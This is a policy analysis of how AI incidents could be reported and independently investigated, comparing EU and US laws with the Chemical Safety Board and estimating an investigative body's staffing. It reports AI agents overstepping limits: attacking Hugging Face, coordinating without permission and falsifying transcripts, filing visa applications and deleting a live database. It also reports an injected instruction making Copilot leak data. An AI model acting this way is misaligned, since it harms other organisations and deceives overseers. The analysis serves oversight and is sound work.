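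Categories would work for counting incidents, but a full investigation needs to explain what happened. An entry such as "Agent misused a tool; data lost" would protect Replit's secrets, but other companies would learn very little from it. The EU's aviation rules offer a better model for routine reports, since they make reporting compulsory, require identifying details to be removed, and protect the people who report. For the few incidents investigated in full, a public account could describe the shared database and the lack of a block on the command without printing Replit's code.

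Privacy is also less of an obstacle when the user wants an investigation. Lemkin was already publishing his screenshots, and he would probably have agreed to release the whole conversation to an investigator. A law could let affected customers authorise the release directly, so that a company couldn't refuse by citing their privacy. The release could omit the executives' details, because investigators would need the commands and the number of deleted records but not the names.

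### When the deployer has the weights

If Replit had downloaded an open-weight model and run it on its own computers, investigators could have downloaded the same model. They could then have queried it, inspected its internals and kept a copy for as long as they liked without anyone's permission, even if the developer had stopped offering it.

But they would have depended much more on the deployer's honesty, because no API provider would have had its own record of the requests. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, examined 20 ways of monitoring, verifying and controlling AI models in use. Fifteen had a basis in existing commercial products, but Ansari found that they were ready only if the deployer cooperated. A deployer might, for example, lie about which model it was running.

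The deployer might also have changed the model. Many deployers fine-tune open models, or train them further on their own data, which can remove the developer's safeguards. Investigators would then need the deployer's modified weights, because the public version might behave differently. They could confirm that they had the right file by checking its hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, but only if somebody had recorded the hash before the incident. If the deployer rented its computers, the cloud company might have records of when it used them, though perhaps not of what the model did.

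Repairs would also be slower, because each deployer would have to install them itself, as with Log4j. If the fault lay in the model's training, only the developer would have the records, and they might be in a country where the investigators had no powers.

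## Reporting laws and the power to investigate

No AI law appears to have obliged anyone to report the Replit deletion, and the public heard of it only because Lemkin posted about it. In aviation, the operator must notify the NTSB immediately after an accident and preserve the wreckage and records until investigators take them over. An investigation body for AI would need a similar way to learn of incidents and the power to investigate them.

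The EU, several American states and the White House now require or ask for reports of AI incidents.

| Rule | Who reports | Deadline | Recipient | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider, and any deployer that notices an incident | 15 days (10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure) | National authorities | Law, but postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
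| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Developer | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | The Commission's AI Office | In force |
| California, SB 53 | Developer | 15 days (24 hours if lives are in imminent danger) | Office of Emergency Services | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developer | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
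| AI Incident Reporting Act | Developer | 7 days | US Commerce Department | Bill in Congress |
| White House task force | Developer | Immediately | Federal officials | Demand with no statute behind it |
| NIST, NSA and CISA guidance | Mainly developers | None binding | The three agencies | Voluntary |

### Europe's two reporting duties

The AI Act treats AI systems separately from the general-purpose models underneath them. If a high-risk system causes a serious incident, Article 73 requires its provider to report to the market surveillance authority, a national product regulator, in the country where it happened. A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

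- a death or serious harm to somebody's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider must report an incident once it establishes that its system probably contributed, and no later than 15 days after learning of it. Under Article 26, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider and the authorities.

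Article 73 also helps preserve evidence. A provider must investigate without delay, but it must inform the authorities before its investigation alters the system in a way that could affect later work on the causes. Replit, which changed its product within weeks, had no such duty. The EU has postponed its high-risk rules, so Article 73 has almost nothing to apply to before December 2027.

The other duty, in Article 55, has applied since August 2025. It requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses this risk. A voluntary code of practice supplies the details. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, and Meta declined.

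Under the code, a developer has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. It then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The reports should include a root cause analysis, and the developer should keep incident records for at least five years.

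The deadlines run from when the developer learns that its model was involved. OpenAI's agents stopped attacking Hugging Face on 13 July, but OpenAI's staff did not connect the attack to them until about 19 July. If the five-day limit applied, it would have expired around 24 July, after both companies had publicly disclosed the attack.

### What the Commission can demand

On paper, the Commission has most of the powers an investigator would want over a developer. Article 91 lets it demand documents and information. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access through an API or other technical means, including source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face.

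The AI Office could in principle use these powers to order the test that METR and Redwood could not run, a replay on the model that a developer has made inaccessible. But the Act gives the Commission these powers to check compliance and investigate systemic risks, and the Commission also decides on fines. An engineer who told the AI Office why her team ignored a warning would be talking to the body that might fine her employer. Aviation law avoids this by separating investigation from punishment.

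The Commission also has no duty to investigate when it receives a report, or to publish what it learns. OpenAI notified the EU authorities about the Hugging Face incident. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief, points out that the EU rules do not require an independent investigation or routine sharing of lessons with other developers.

Oversight is also divided between the AI Office, which oversees the developer's model, and national authorities, which oversee most of the products built on it. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that AI agents blur this division and could delay intervention, and that governments are struggling to pay for the expertise they would need. If a coding agent like Replit's did count as high-risk, a national authority could obtain the deployer's logs and the AI Office could test the developer's model, but the Act makes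 no one responsible for combining the logs with the test results.

### California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have enacted laws that cover the most advanced models and include incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from AEI, a conservative think tank. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that developers with more than $500 million in revenue must also disclose how they assess catastrophic risks, and that they face fines of up to $1 million per violation.

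The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers death or injury after somebody steals or tampers with a model's weights, or after the developer loses control of the model. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

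California officials said that the Hugging Face incident did not meet the reporting threshold, according to GovAI, so the state's law for the most dangerous models did not require OpenAI to report that its agents had broken into another company. Nobody was hurt, and the damage was far below a billion dollars. The clause on deception was the closest fit, since the agents had organised themselves without permission and falsified some of their transcripts, but a lawyer could dispute nearly every term in it.

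Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services collects reports but is not responsible for finding causes. The attorney general enforces the law and can sue. From 2027 the office will publish an anonymised annual summary, but the individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators rewrote it in early 2026 to follow California's law closely, but kept a much shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred. Developers will report to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which will publish its own annual report. New York will therefore learn of incidents sooner than California does, but probably not of many more.

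These laws may not last in their present form. In September, when the Senate was working on a national framework, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined other organisations in urging senators not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal standards.

### Federal demands without a federal duty

No federal law generally requires an AI developer to disclose dangerous behaviour by a model that hasn't yet caused concrete harm. Merken and Scarcella list general laws that might apply. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal data. Alarming behaviour found in a test might not trigger any of these laws. The rule for public companies did not cover Anthropic during its incidents in the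 summer of 2026, because the company did not file for its initial public offering until October.

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June, before the Hugging Face attack. The bill would give developers seven days from discovering dangerous activity to report it to the Commerce Department, which would notify congressional leaders of the most serious incidents within 48 hours, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). It covers dangerous capabilities and security breaches as well as safety incidents.

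The department would decide which models to include, and would set the reporting thresholds after consulting developers and other experts. Consulting developers is sensible because they know most about what their models do, but it would also give them a say in which of their own failures they had to report. Congress had not passed the bill by early December. Like the two bills for a new review board, it will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

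The White House instead announced an executive order and an accord with AI companies on 29 September, and the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with the industry over regulating it (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for advanced AI. The new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*).

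The task force took its first action within days, after Anthropic disclosed that a model had filed visa applications on a State Department website. It told AI companies to report any rogue behaviour and remedy it immediately, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). It also warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, Stan, 2026).

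It is unclear what the task force could do to a company that kept quiet. It has some leverage because one of its four leaders, Andrew Ferguson, chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which can pursue companies for deceiving the public about the safety of their products. An AI developer that hid a known weakness might have done so. But the commission would be punishing the deception, not the failure to report, and would first have to discover it.

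At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the task force asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design a process for developers to report breaches, hacks and other incidents, according to Hoefer. Michael was still discussing it with the companies in mid-November.

On 3 December the task force and the companies agreed deadlines for four goals of the non-binding accord, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, and standards for controlling models should follow in January, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). Like the assessors already working inside OpenAI and Anthropic, the auditors might notice an incident that a company had missed. But the deadlines don't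 give the government access to the auditors' findings.

### Control incidents and near-misses

The most careful federal work of the year is voluntary guidance. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) on 16 October with CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA). The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though it adds that the practices "may also apply to deployers".

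The guidance defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the limits its operator has set on the task or on human oversight. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the organisation. A near-miss is an event that created an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of a control incident but didn't become one. If an attacker directed the agent, for example by hiding instructions in an email, the guidance does not treat the agent's actions as the primary cause of a control incident.

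These definitions would have given an investigator far more cases than California's law would. The table applies these definitions, California's law and the EU's rules to incidents from 2025 and 2026. Most of the entries are based on a plain reading of the definitions, because no authority has ruled on them.

| Incident | California | EU | Federal guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | No, according to state officials | Perhaps; OpenAI notified the authorities | Control incident |
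| Anthropic's model files visa applications | No | Probably not | Control incident |
| Replit's agent deletes a live database | No | Probably not | Probably a control incident |
| A hidden instruction makes Copilot leak data | No | Probably not, since researchers found the flaw first | No, because an attacker directed it |
| A shop's agent gives the wrong returns deadline | No | No | No |

The heater customer's case doesn't qualify anywhere, even if 400 shops have the same fault, because the agent did its job badly but didn't exceed its limits, and no single loss was serious. The guidance may also treat attacks too strictly for an investigator's purposes, because a model that readily follows hidden instructions has a weakness that could affect every deployer, whoever wrote the email.

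Much of the guidance corresponds to what went wrong over the summer. It says organisations should tell agents exactly what is in scope, restrict their internet access and prevent them from communicating through unintended channels. AISI had left an instruction out of its test, and OpenAI's agents had set up a message board. According to Hoefer's summary, organisations should respond to an incident by preserving the evidence, reconstructing what the agents did and analysing the root cause. They should also keep tamper-resistant logs, write an after-action report and strengthen their controls before letting the agents resume.

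These records would be about as good as an investigator could want, but the company would investigate the incident itself and decide how serious it was. NIST, NSA and CISA ask each organisation to set its own severity criteria and leave severity scores to future work. Until that work is finished, two developers could score the same event very differently, and an investigator choosing cases by severity would be relying on each company's assessment of its own incidents.

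### Deployers outside the duty

California's law, New York's law and Moran's bill all place the duty to report on developers. This means few companies have to report, and it suits incidents like the Hugging Face attack, which began inside a developer's own tests, but not faults that first appear in somebody else's product. A customer with a complaint about the heater goes to the shop, and the developer may never learn that its model gave the answer.

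The EU is the exception because deployers there will also have to report, but only serious incidents involving high-risk systems. Gardhouse and colleagues call the splitting of responsibility for an agent among several companies the "many hands problem". In one of their examples, staff at the *Wall Street Journal* got an AI agent running a vending machine at the newspaper's headquarters to give away a games console and lose more than $1,000. Anthropic had supplied the model. No reporting law would cover that incident, and none should, but the same readiness to give in to customers could be expensive in an agent that approves refunds.

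American officials know about this gap. More than 400 people took part in a NIST workshop on managing AI incidents in May 2026. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced the resulting report and listed evidence collection, information sharing and the division of responsibility between developers, deployers and users as areas for future work.

Requiring every deployer to report to the government would probably be a mistake. Thousands of shops would report thousands of wrong answers, and the government would have no way to tell which ones had a shared cause. A duty to tell the developer, like the one in Article 26, would take much less work, and the developer could then report patterns across its customers. This would work only if the developer looked for patterns and admitted to them, so investigators would need the right to see the original complaints.

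*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine reporting systems in older industries, some run by regulators and others by agencies that don't regulate. It considers the roles of compulsory thresholds and voluntary channels. Its definition of an incident includes near-misses.

### Models that nobody has released

Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an unreleased OpenAI research model. Constantin (2026) observed in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that Europe's reporting rules may not cover such a model. The AI Act doesn't apply to research, testing and development before a developer puts a model on the market. OpenAI's legal duty to report the attack may therefore have depended on the one agent in twenty that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

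California's law has the opposite weakness. It covers a model as soon as the developer starts to train it, but hardly any laboratory incidents will kill or injure anyone. Developers run their most capable models internally before anyone else can use them, and several of the worst incidents in 2026 came from tests. In the letter it signed, ARI complains that companies have "not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models".

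GovAI recommends extending the laws to near-misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends that laws specify which data developers must preserve and make it easier to trace an agent to whoever is running it. Easier tracing would have helped Hugging Face identify its attackers sooner.

### Reports without investigators

A wider definition would produce more reports, but someone would still have to work out what happened, and under nearly all of these rules that is the company. Article 73 requires the provider to investigate. The code of practice and the American guidance both call for a root cause analysis from the developer. Moran's bill, as PYMNTS describes it, is about getting information to the government quickly.

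A company's own analysis can be good, as parts of OpenAI's were. But Cruise's written report left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian, and Microsoft corrected its blog post only after the Cyber Safety Review Board asked about it. An emergency office that files a developer's report and counts it in an annual summary will not question the report in this way.

GovAI would require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near-misses. Developers would also have to plan how to fix what went wrong, and somebody would check that they had done so and share the lessons with the rest of the industry. Much of that sharing is currently private. Developers including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have agreed to exchange information on vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, but Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications*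 (2025) found it unclear how exactly they use the agreement. A deployer that isn't a member has no way to know whether members are already circulating a warning about the model it uses.

### What a candid report can cost

The most useful incident report explains what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor would want the same information. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". Constantin calls this sentence careful, but a lawyer suing the company would call it an admission that the harm was foreseeable.

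Under the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a plaintiff generally can't use a safety improvement made after an accident to prove negligence, because otherwise companies might hesitate to make improvements. This protection does not normally extend to a company's written analysis of why the accident happened. A developer can therefore fix its monitoring system with little legal risk, but explaining in detail why the old system failed is riskier.

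Developers' legal risk may grow. In October a House Democrat published draft legislation to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Prosecutors might also use existing fraud or hacking laws, arguing that a company knowingly or recklessly allowed an AI system's misconduct, as Merken and Scarcella explain. There are good reasons to let victims sue and to prosecute reckless companies. But a developer's lawyers will consider the risk of both when they edit an incident report, and a report can meet a legal deadline while revealing very little.

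### Confidentiality and immunity

Lawmakers could protect reports in several ways, which affect victims differently. Keeping a report confidential, as California does, stops journalists and competitors from obtaining it on request, but a court could still order the developer to produce its own copy. Making a report inadmissible in damages suits, as Congress did with the NTSB's, still lets the victim prove the same facts with other evidence. Immunity goes further because it exempts the company from some penalty. The FAA, for example, normally waives the penalty for a pilot who promptly reports an inadvertent violation to NASA's scheme, though not if the pilot has committed a crime or had an accident.

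*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a 2024 proposal from the think tank IAPS, suggested protecting developers from legal liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also suggested legal sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting. GovAI recommends trying out safe harbours, which legally protect companies that meet certain conditions, to encourage early and candid reports.

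The White House may already have begun such a trial. In November the task force advised federal agencies to limit, for 12 months, the regulatory liability of companies that voluntarily report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, an article on a software company's website. Officials reportedly thought the existing standards for taking action discouraged companies from sharing information. A month earlier, the task force had been threatening developers that failed to report.

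It is unclear who would benefit. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), citing Reuters, describes the meeting on 12 November as partly about encouraging banks, energy companies and emergency services to report attacks that use AI. Protecting these organisations, as victims of attacks, is easier to justify than protecting a developer whose own model carried one out.

For developers, making what they disclose inadmissible in court seems better than granting them blanket immunity. Hugging Face could still have used its own logs to sue OpenAI, and OpenAI's engineers could have explained their decisions without giving Hugging Face evidence for its case. Blanket immunity would let a company escape liability to a victim by promptly admitting what it did. A company should also lose any protection if it leaves out something important, because without that condition Cruise would have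 qualified.

The November advice would not have given OpenAI's engineers that assurance in any case. It was addressed to federal agencies, so Alabama could continue its investigation and private plaintiffs could still sue. Unlike a task force without statutory authority, Congress could keep incident reports out of damages suits nationwide.

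## The Chemical Safety Board and an estimate of the AI caseload

A body that received all the reports these laws might produce would have to decide how many it could investigate. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) has faced this problem for years. It is responsible for investigating fires, explosions and toxic releases at thousands of refineries, factories and warehouses. Like the NTSB, it recommends changes but can't make rules or fine anyone. It has about a tenth of the NTSB's staff and budget.

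### Six investigations from 120 reports

Congress created the Chemical Safety Board (CSB) in 1990, and it began work in 1998. In the fiscal year ending in September 2025, it had 42 full-time staff and a budget of $14.4 million, according to its *Performance and Accountability Report* (2026). Since March 2020, companies have had to report any accidental release that causes a death, a serious injury or substantial property damage. In fiscal year 2025, the CSB received 120 reports and opened six investigations, or one for every 20 reports. It also finished four investigations, which had taken between 365 and 465 days.

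Congress charged the CSB with investigating every release above that threshold, but the board can't even cover all the fatal ones. It had received 586 reports when Safety+Health published *Chemical Safety Board says reporting rule is yielding lessons learned*, and 90 of them involved deaths, or roughly 16 a year. Former members say the board has had to prioritize the accidents with the most deaths or the widest relevance to the industry, according to Chemical Processing's *Congress Considers Drastic Budget Cuts to Chemical Safety Board*.

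The results are consistent with that priority. In the three years to September 2025 the CSB published reports on 24 incidents, in which 28 people died. It has also begun publishing short summaries of incidents it could not send anyone to, and 14 people died in the first 81 of these. But those 81 incidents did more than $3.5 billion of damage, at least as much as the 24 it investigated, so choosing by death toll left some very expensive accidents without an independent explanation.

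By September 2025 the CSB had closed 902 of the 1,025 recommendations it had made, or 88 per cent. The NTSB's figure of 82 per cent is a stricter measure, because it leaves out recommendations that the agency closed after the recipient refused. Many of the CSB's recommendations go to trade associations, standards bodies and regulators. Through them, a board with six new cases a year can influence plants it will never visit. An AI body would need similar recipients to reach thousands of deployers.

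### The backlog and the attempts at closure

The CSB has sometimes fallen far behind. Truthout's *Trump Shutters Federal Agency That Investigates Industrial Chemical Explosions*, whose headline was premature, reported that the CSB had 14 unfinished investigations when President Biden took office in 2021. President Trump had left many posts unfilled in his first term, and the board and its director had spent months in conflict. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Threatens Key OSHA Ally With Plan for Chemical Safety Cuts* reported that some of the cases dated from 2016. The CSB cleared the backlog in December 2023.

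Findings from a refinery accident can still be useful seven years later because refineries keep their equipment for decades, but after that long hardly anybody would still be using the model involved in an AI incident. An AI body could not let cases wait like this, so it would have to turn more of them away at the start.

The Trump administration has tried six times to end the Chemical Safety Board's funding. *Trump budget would eliminate agency investigating Longview chemical disaster* (Sherwood, 2026) reports that the White House calls the board "redundant", because the environmental and workplace safety regulators can investigate chemical accidents, and considers its independence from the president unconstitutional. The board's *Budget Request FY 2027* accordingly requests $0.

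Congress has kept the agency running each time. It provided $14 million for the 2026 fiscal year (King & Spalding, *Chemical Safety Board Retains Funding in FY 2026 Budget*, 2026). House Republicans then proposed $8.2 million for 2027. On 26 May 2026, a tank failed at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, killing 11 workers. Eight days later, the House Appropriations Committee restored the full $14 million (Office of Rep. Marie Gluesenkamp Perez, *Gluesenkamp Perez Secures Full Funding for Federal Agency Investigating Mill Incident*, 2026). That bill had not become law by the end of November. A stopgap law funded the government until 11 December (Trapnell, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, 2026). The stopgap bills that both chambers passed in the summer kept agencies such as the CSB at their 2026 funding level (Congressional Research Service, *Interior, Environment,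 and Related Agencies*, 2026).

The CSB has survived better than the Cyber Safety Review Board because Congress created it by statute. But three of its five board seats are empty, and uncertain funding has affected its work. The CSB will not investigate an October 2025 explosion at a Chevron refinery in California because of a government shutdown and a lack of money, according to the University of Michigan School of Public Health's *Refinery fires, other chemical disasters may no longer get safety investigations*.

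Investigators did go to Longview, and within about three months the Chemical Safety Board (2026) announced that the company had been told in July 2025 that the tank was unfit for service and could fail. Nobody knows whether the Chevron refinery had a similar warning on file. For AI, even a short gap in funding could last longer than a company keeps its logs.

### Three counts of AI incidents

The CSB's count of 120 reports has no official AI equivalent. No government appears to have published a count of the reports it has received under the new AI laws, and California's first annual summary is not due until 2027, so an estimate of the AI caseload has to rely on unofficial counts.

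| Source | Number | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | 362 in 2025, up from 233 in 2024 | Alleged harms and near-harms that editors accept, mostly from the news | Events outside the English-language press, and most that nobody publicised |
| OECD monitor | 435 in January 2026; six-month average of 326 a month | Incidents that software finds in news reports in many languages | Anything the press doesn't cover |
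| METR | 44 in total | AI agents that clearly acted against their users' intentions | Anything companies didn't notice or disclose, and ordinary mistakes |

The first two rows come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by a university institute. At its recent average rate, the OECD's monitor would record about 3,900 incidents a year, nearly 11 times as many as the AI Incident Database recorded in 2025. Most of that gap must come from how the two sources count incidents.

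Incident counts based on press reports depend heavily on who is looking for the reports. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) found that four named people had submitted about half of the AI Incident Database's 657 entries by May 2024. One prolific contributor told Richards and colleagues that he or she stopped looking for further articles on an incident when they contained nothing new, or when time ran out. If such a contributor stopped submitting for a while, the count might fall even if AI had not become safer.

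Newspapers also favor surprise and controversy, which have little to do with an investigator's work, so they cover a celebrity deepfake more readily than a wrong returns deadline. Richards and colleagues found 44 entries about scams, nearly all of which used deepfakes. In those cases the AI usually did what the criminal wanted, and the police would be better placed to investigate than an accident body. Agarwal and Nene also found it hard to judge from the entries how severe an incident was. Without knowing the severity, an investigation body can't tell whether a case would need a day's work or a year's.

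Companies know of many more incidents than the press does. In both 2024 and 2025, 8 per cent of organisations in a survey by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey reported AI incidents. Among those, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30 to 50 per cent. If 100,000 similar organisations used AI, about 8,000 would have had at least one incident, far more than either database records in a year. McGregor (2026), the founder of the AI Incident Database, writes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that many companies avoid formal records of harm and instead keep "incident analogues", such as user complaints and bug reports. An investigation body with the power to compel access would have to learn to use these.

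METR's list has different gaps. According to METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, 18 of the 44 incidents came from its own tests of models, where it found more than 100 cases of cheating and kept the most interesting. Another 21 came from documents Anthropic published about its models, three from an OpenAI blog post, and two from anonymous companies. Anthropic's large share probably reflects how much it discloses. METR can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't disclose. The list is useful as a set of candidates for investigation, but it doesn't measure how often incidents occur.

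### How many investigators?

A rough formula can show which of these unknowns matter most:

staff = s × d × [(1 − m)R + mR/k] ÷ 220

The part in square brackets is the number of distinct causes behind a year's reports, so a group of reports with the same cause counts only once. The body investigates a fraction of these causes, each investigation takes a certain number of person-days, and one person works about 220 days a year.

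| Symbol | Meaning | Assumed value | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | Reports a year | 2,000 | Between the AI Incident Database's 362 and the OECD monitor's 3,900 |
| m | Share of reports due to shared causes | 0, 0.3 or 0.9 | Unknown, so the estimate tries three values |
| k | Reports per shared cause | 20 | A guess |
| s | Fraction of distinct causes investigated | 5% | The CSB's rate in 2025 |
| d | Person-days per case | 400 | Five people for 16 weeks |

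Suppose m is 0.3. Then 1,400 reports have causes of their own, and the other 600 come from 30 faults in models, each producing 20 reports. That makes 1,430 distinct causes. The body investigates 5 per cent of them, or about 72, which takes 28,600 person-days and therefore requires 130 people.

| Share due to shared causes (m) | Distinct causes | Cases investigated | Staff needed |
|---|---|---|---|
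| 0 | 2,000 | 100 | 182 |
| 0.3 | 1,430 | 72 | 130 |
| 0.9 | 290 | 15 | 26 |

The CSB and the NTSB each cost about $330,000 to $340,000 a year per employee, including everything from travel to laboratories. At that rate, the body would cost about $60 million a year if no reports had shared causes and about $9 million if 90 per cent did.

Having few developers therefore reduces the work only to the extent that the faults lie in their models. If 1,400 deployers have each made a different mistake with a prompt, a database or a permission, there are still 1,400 separate causes to investigate, even if all the models came from the same five companies. The number of reports per shared fault matters little. Raising it from 20 to 400 would reduce the staff needed with m at 0.3 only from 130 to 127, because nearly all the work comes from the separate causes.

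Nobody has measured m. Richards and colleagues found that the developer was also the deployer in almost 45 per cent of the 962 incidents they studied, and that neither was known in 9.4 per cent. In the first group, an investigator could get most of the evidence from one company, but we can't tell from these figures where the fault lay. Many of the incidents in that group involved Tesla's cars or social media feeds, which have little in common with a model sold to thousands of shops.

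m would also depend on who has to report. Developers would mostly report misbehaviour by their own models, as in METR's list, so if only they had to report, m would probably be high and R low. Deployers would add thousands of reports about faulty prompts and missing permissions, which would lower m. A body that relied on the reports now required in California could be very small, but it would not receive a report about the heater.

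The number of reports is just as uncertain. With m at 0.3, the AI Incident Database's 362 entries would require 24 people, and the OECD monitor's annual rate would require about 254 people. The formula also assumes someone already knows which reports belong together. If staff spent one day sorting each of the 2,000 reports, the body would need nine more people.

### Is 400 days realistic?

By the standards of existing boards, 400 person-days is short for a major investigation. A former CSB investigator told the Seattle Times, in the article that Chemical Processing republished, that the agency might send 20 or so investigators to a major accident. A team of that size would use 400 person-days in four working weeks. Dividing the yearly working days of the CSB's whole staff by the six cases it opened in 2025 gives 1,540 person-days per case. This overstates the time spent on investigation,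 because the staff also follow up recommendations, make safety videos and run the agency.

The NTSB's 412 employees produced 1,436 reports in 2025, an average of one for every 63 person-days. That average may hide two very different kinds of work, because the board members adopted only 18 of the reports. If those 18 took half of all staff time, which is only a guess, each needed about 2,500 person-days, and each of the others about 32.

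An AI investigation might be cheaper because there is no wreckage to recover. But if a full case took 2,000 person-days, the estimate with m at 0.3 would rise from 130 people to 650, more than the NTSB employs. To stay at 130, the body would have to investigate 1 per cent of causes instead of 5, or about 14 cases a year, which is close to the number of reports the NTSB's board adopts.

The Hugging Face investigation suggests a much lower figure. Wijk and two colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, or 18 person-days on site. If every case took 18 person-days, six people could handle all 72 cases. But 18 is a minimum, because it excludes the work the investigators did elsewhere, including much of the writing, and the time of the OpenAI staff who gathered the data. The investigators also had a narrow remit and could not replay the attack.

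METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. It would include running all the models involved, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar behaviour. For the most thorough investigations, METR also suggests removing parts of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes, which requires at least partly retraining a model. Five people for 16 weeks seems a reasonable middle estimate for a full investigation, though it could take far longer if the company is hostile.

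### Which cases to choose

The obvious rule is to choose incidents by severity, and an AI body should judge severity partly by what could have happened, as the NTSB did with the door plug. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face would rank below many ordinary frauds if judged only by actual harm. Novelty is also a good reason to investigate, because investigators will probably learn less from the tenth database deletion by an agent with too many permissions than from the first.

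The number of deployers exposed deserves more weight in choosing cases than it would in aviation. With m at 0.3, a body that picked 72 causes at random would explain only about 100 of the 2,000 reports. If it investigated all 30 shared causes and then 42 others, it would explain about 640 reports with the same 130 people. If it investigated only the shared causes, it would explain 600 reports with 55 people.

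At first, investigators would have to guess which reports share a cause. They could improve their guesses by requiring every report to name the model and its version, and by running a replay when several deployers describe similar behaviour. A developer could also say how many customers use that version. Replay would usually take little work at this stage, because investigators would only be checking whether the fault recurs without one deployer's prompt and tools.

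No single rule should be required in every case. The Hugging Face attack exposed no deployers in the usual sense, but it was new and potentially severe. The heater fault is neither new nor severe in any one shop, and would qualify only because so many shops have it.

A body should also examine some reports at random. Examining 100 a year, at ten days each, would occupy fewer than five people. The body would catch some cases that its selection rules had wrongly rejected. If ten days was enough to tell whether the fault lay in the model, it would also get the first real estimate of m, accurate to within about nine percentage points if the true value were 0.3. After a year or two, it would have a much better idea of how many investigators it needed.

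### Leaving routine cases to companies

With m at 0.3, the body would leave about 1,360 causes uninvestigated each year. The NTSB handles its routine accidents with short staff reports. The CSB lacks the resources to do the same, so it bases its incident summaries on what the companies report. Its fourth volume of summaries, published in February, gives a probable cause for each of 13 incidents that together killed two people and did over $1 billion of damage (Chemical Safety Board, 2026).

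Chemical Facility Security News' *CSB Publishes Volume 4 of Their Incident Reports Series* (2026) judges that these company investigations fall below the CSB's technical standards but are still valuable. The summaries contain no recommendations, so readers have to work out the lessons themselves. A chemical engineer can probably do that, but the owner of an online shop probably can't, so a similar series on AI would need at least a sentence of advice in each entry.

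AI companies haven't done this well voluntarily. Richards and colleagues examined the company responses recorded in the AI Incident Database and found only five that were official and proactive. In all five, the company said it intended to learn from the incident but didn't explain what it had learned or would do differently. A body that delegated routine cases would need to set the questions for companies to answer, such as which model version was running, what the agent had permission to do and whether the company could reproduce the fault.

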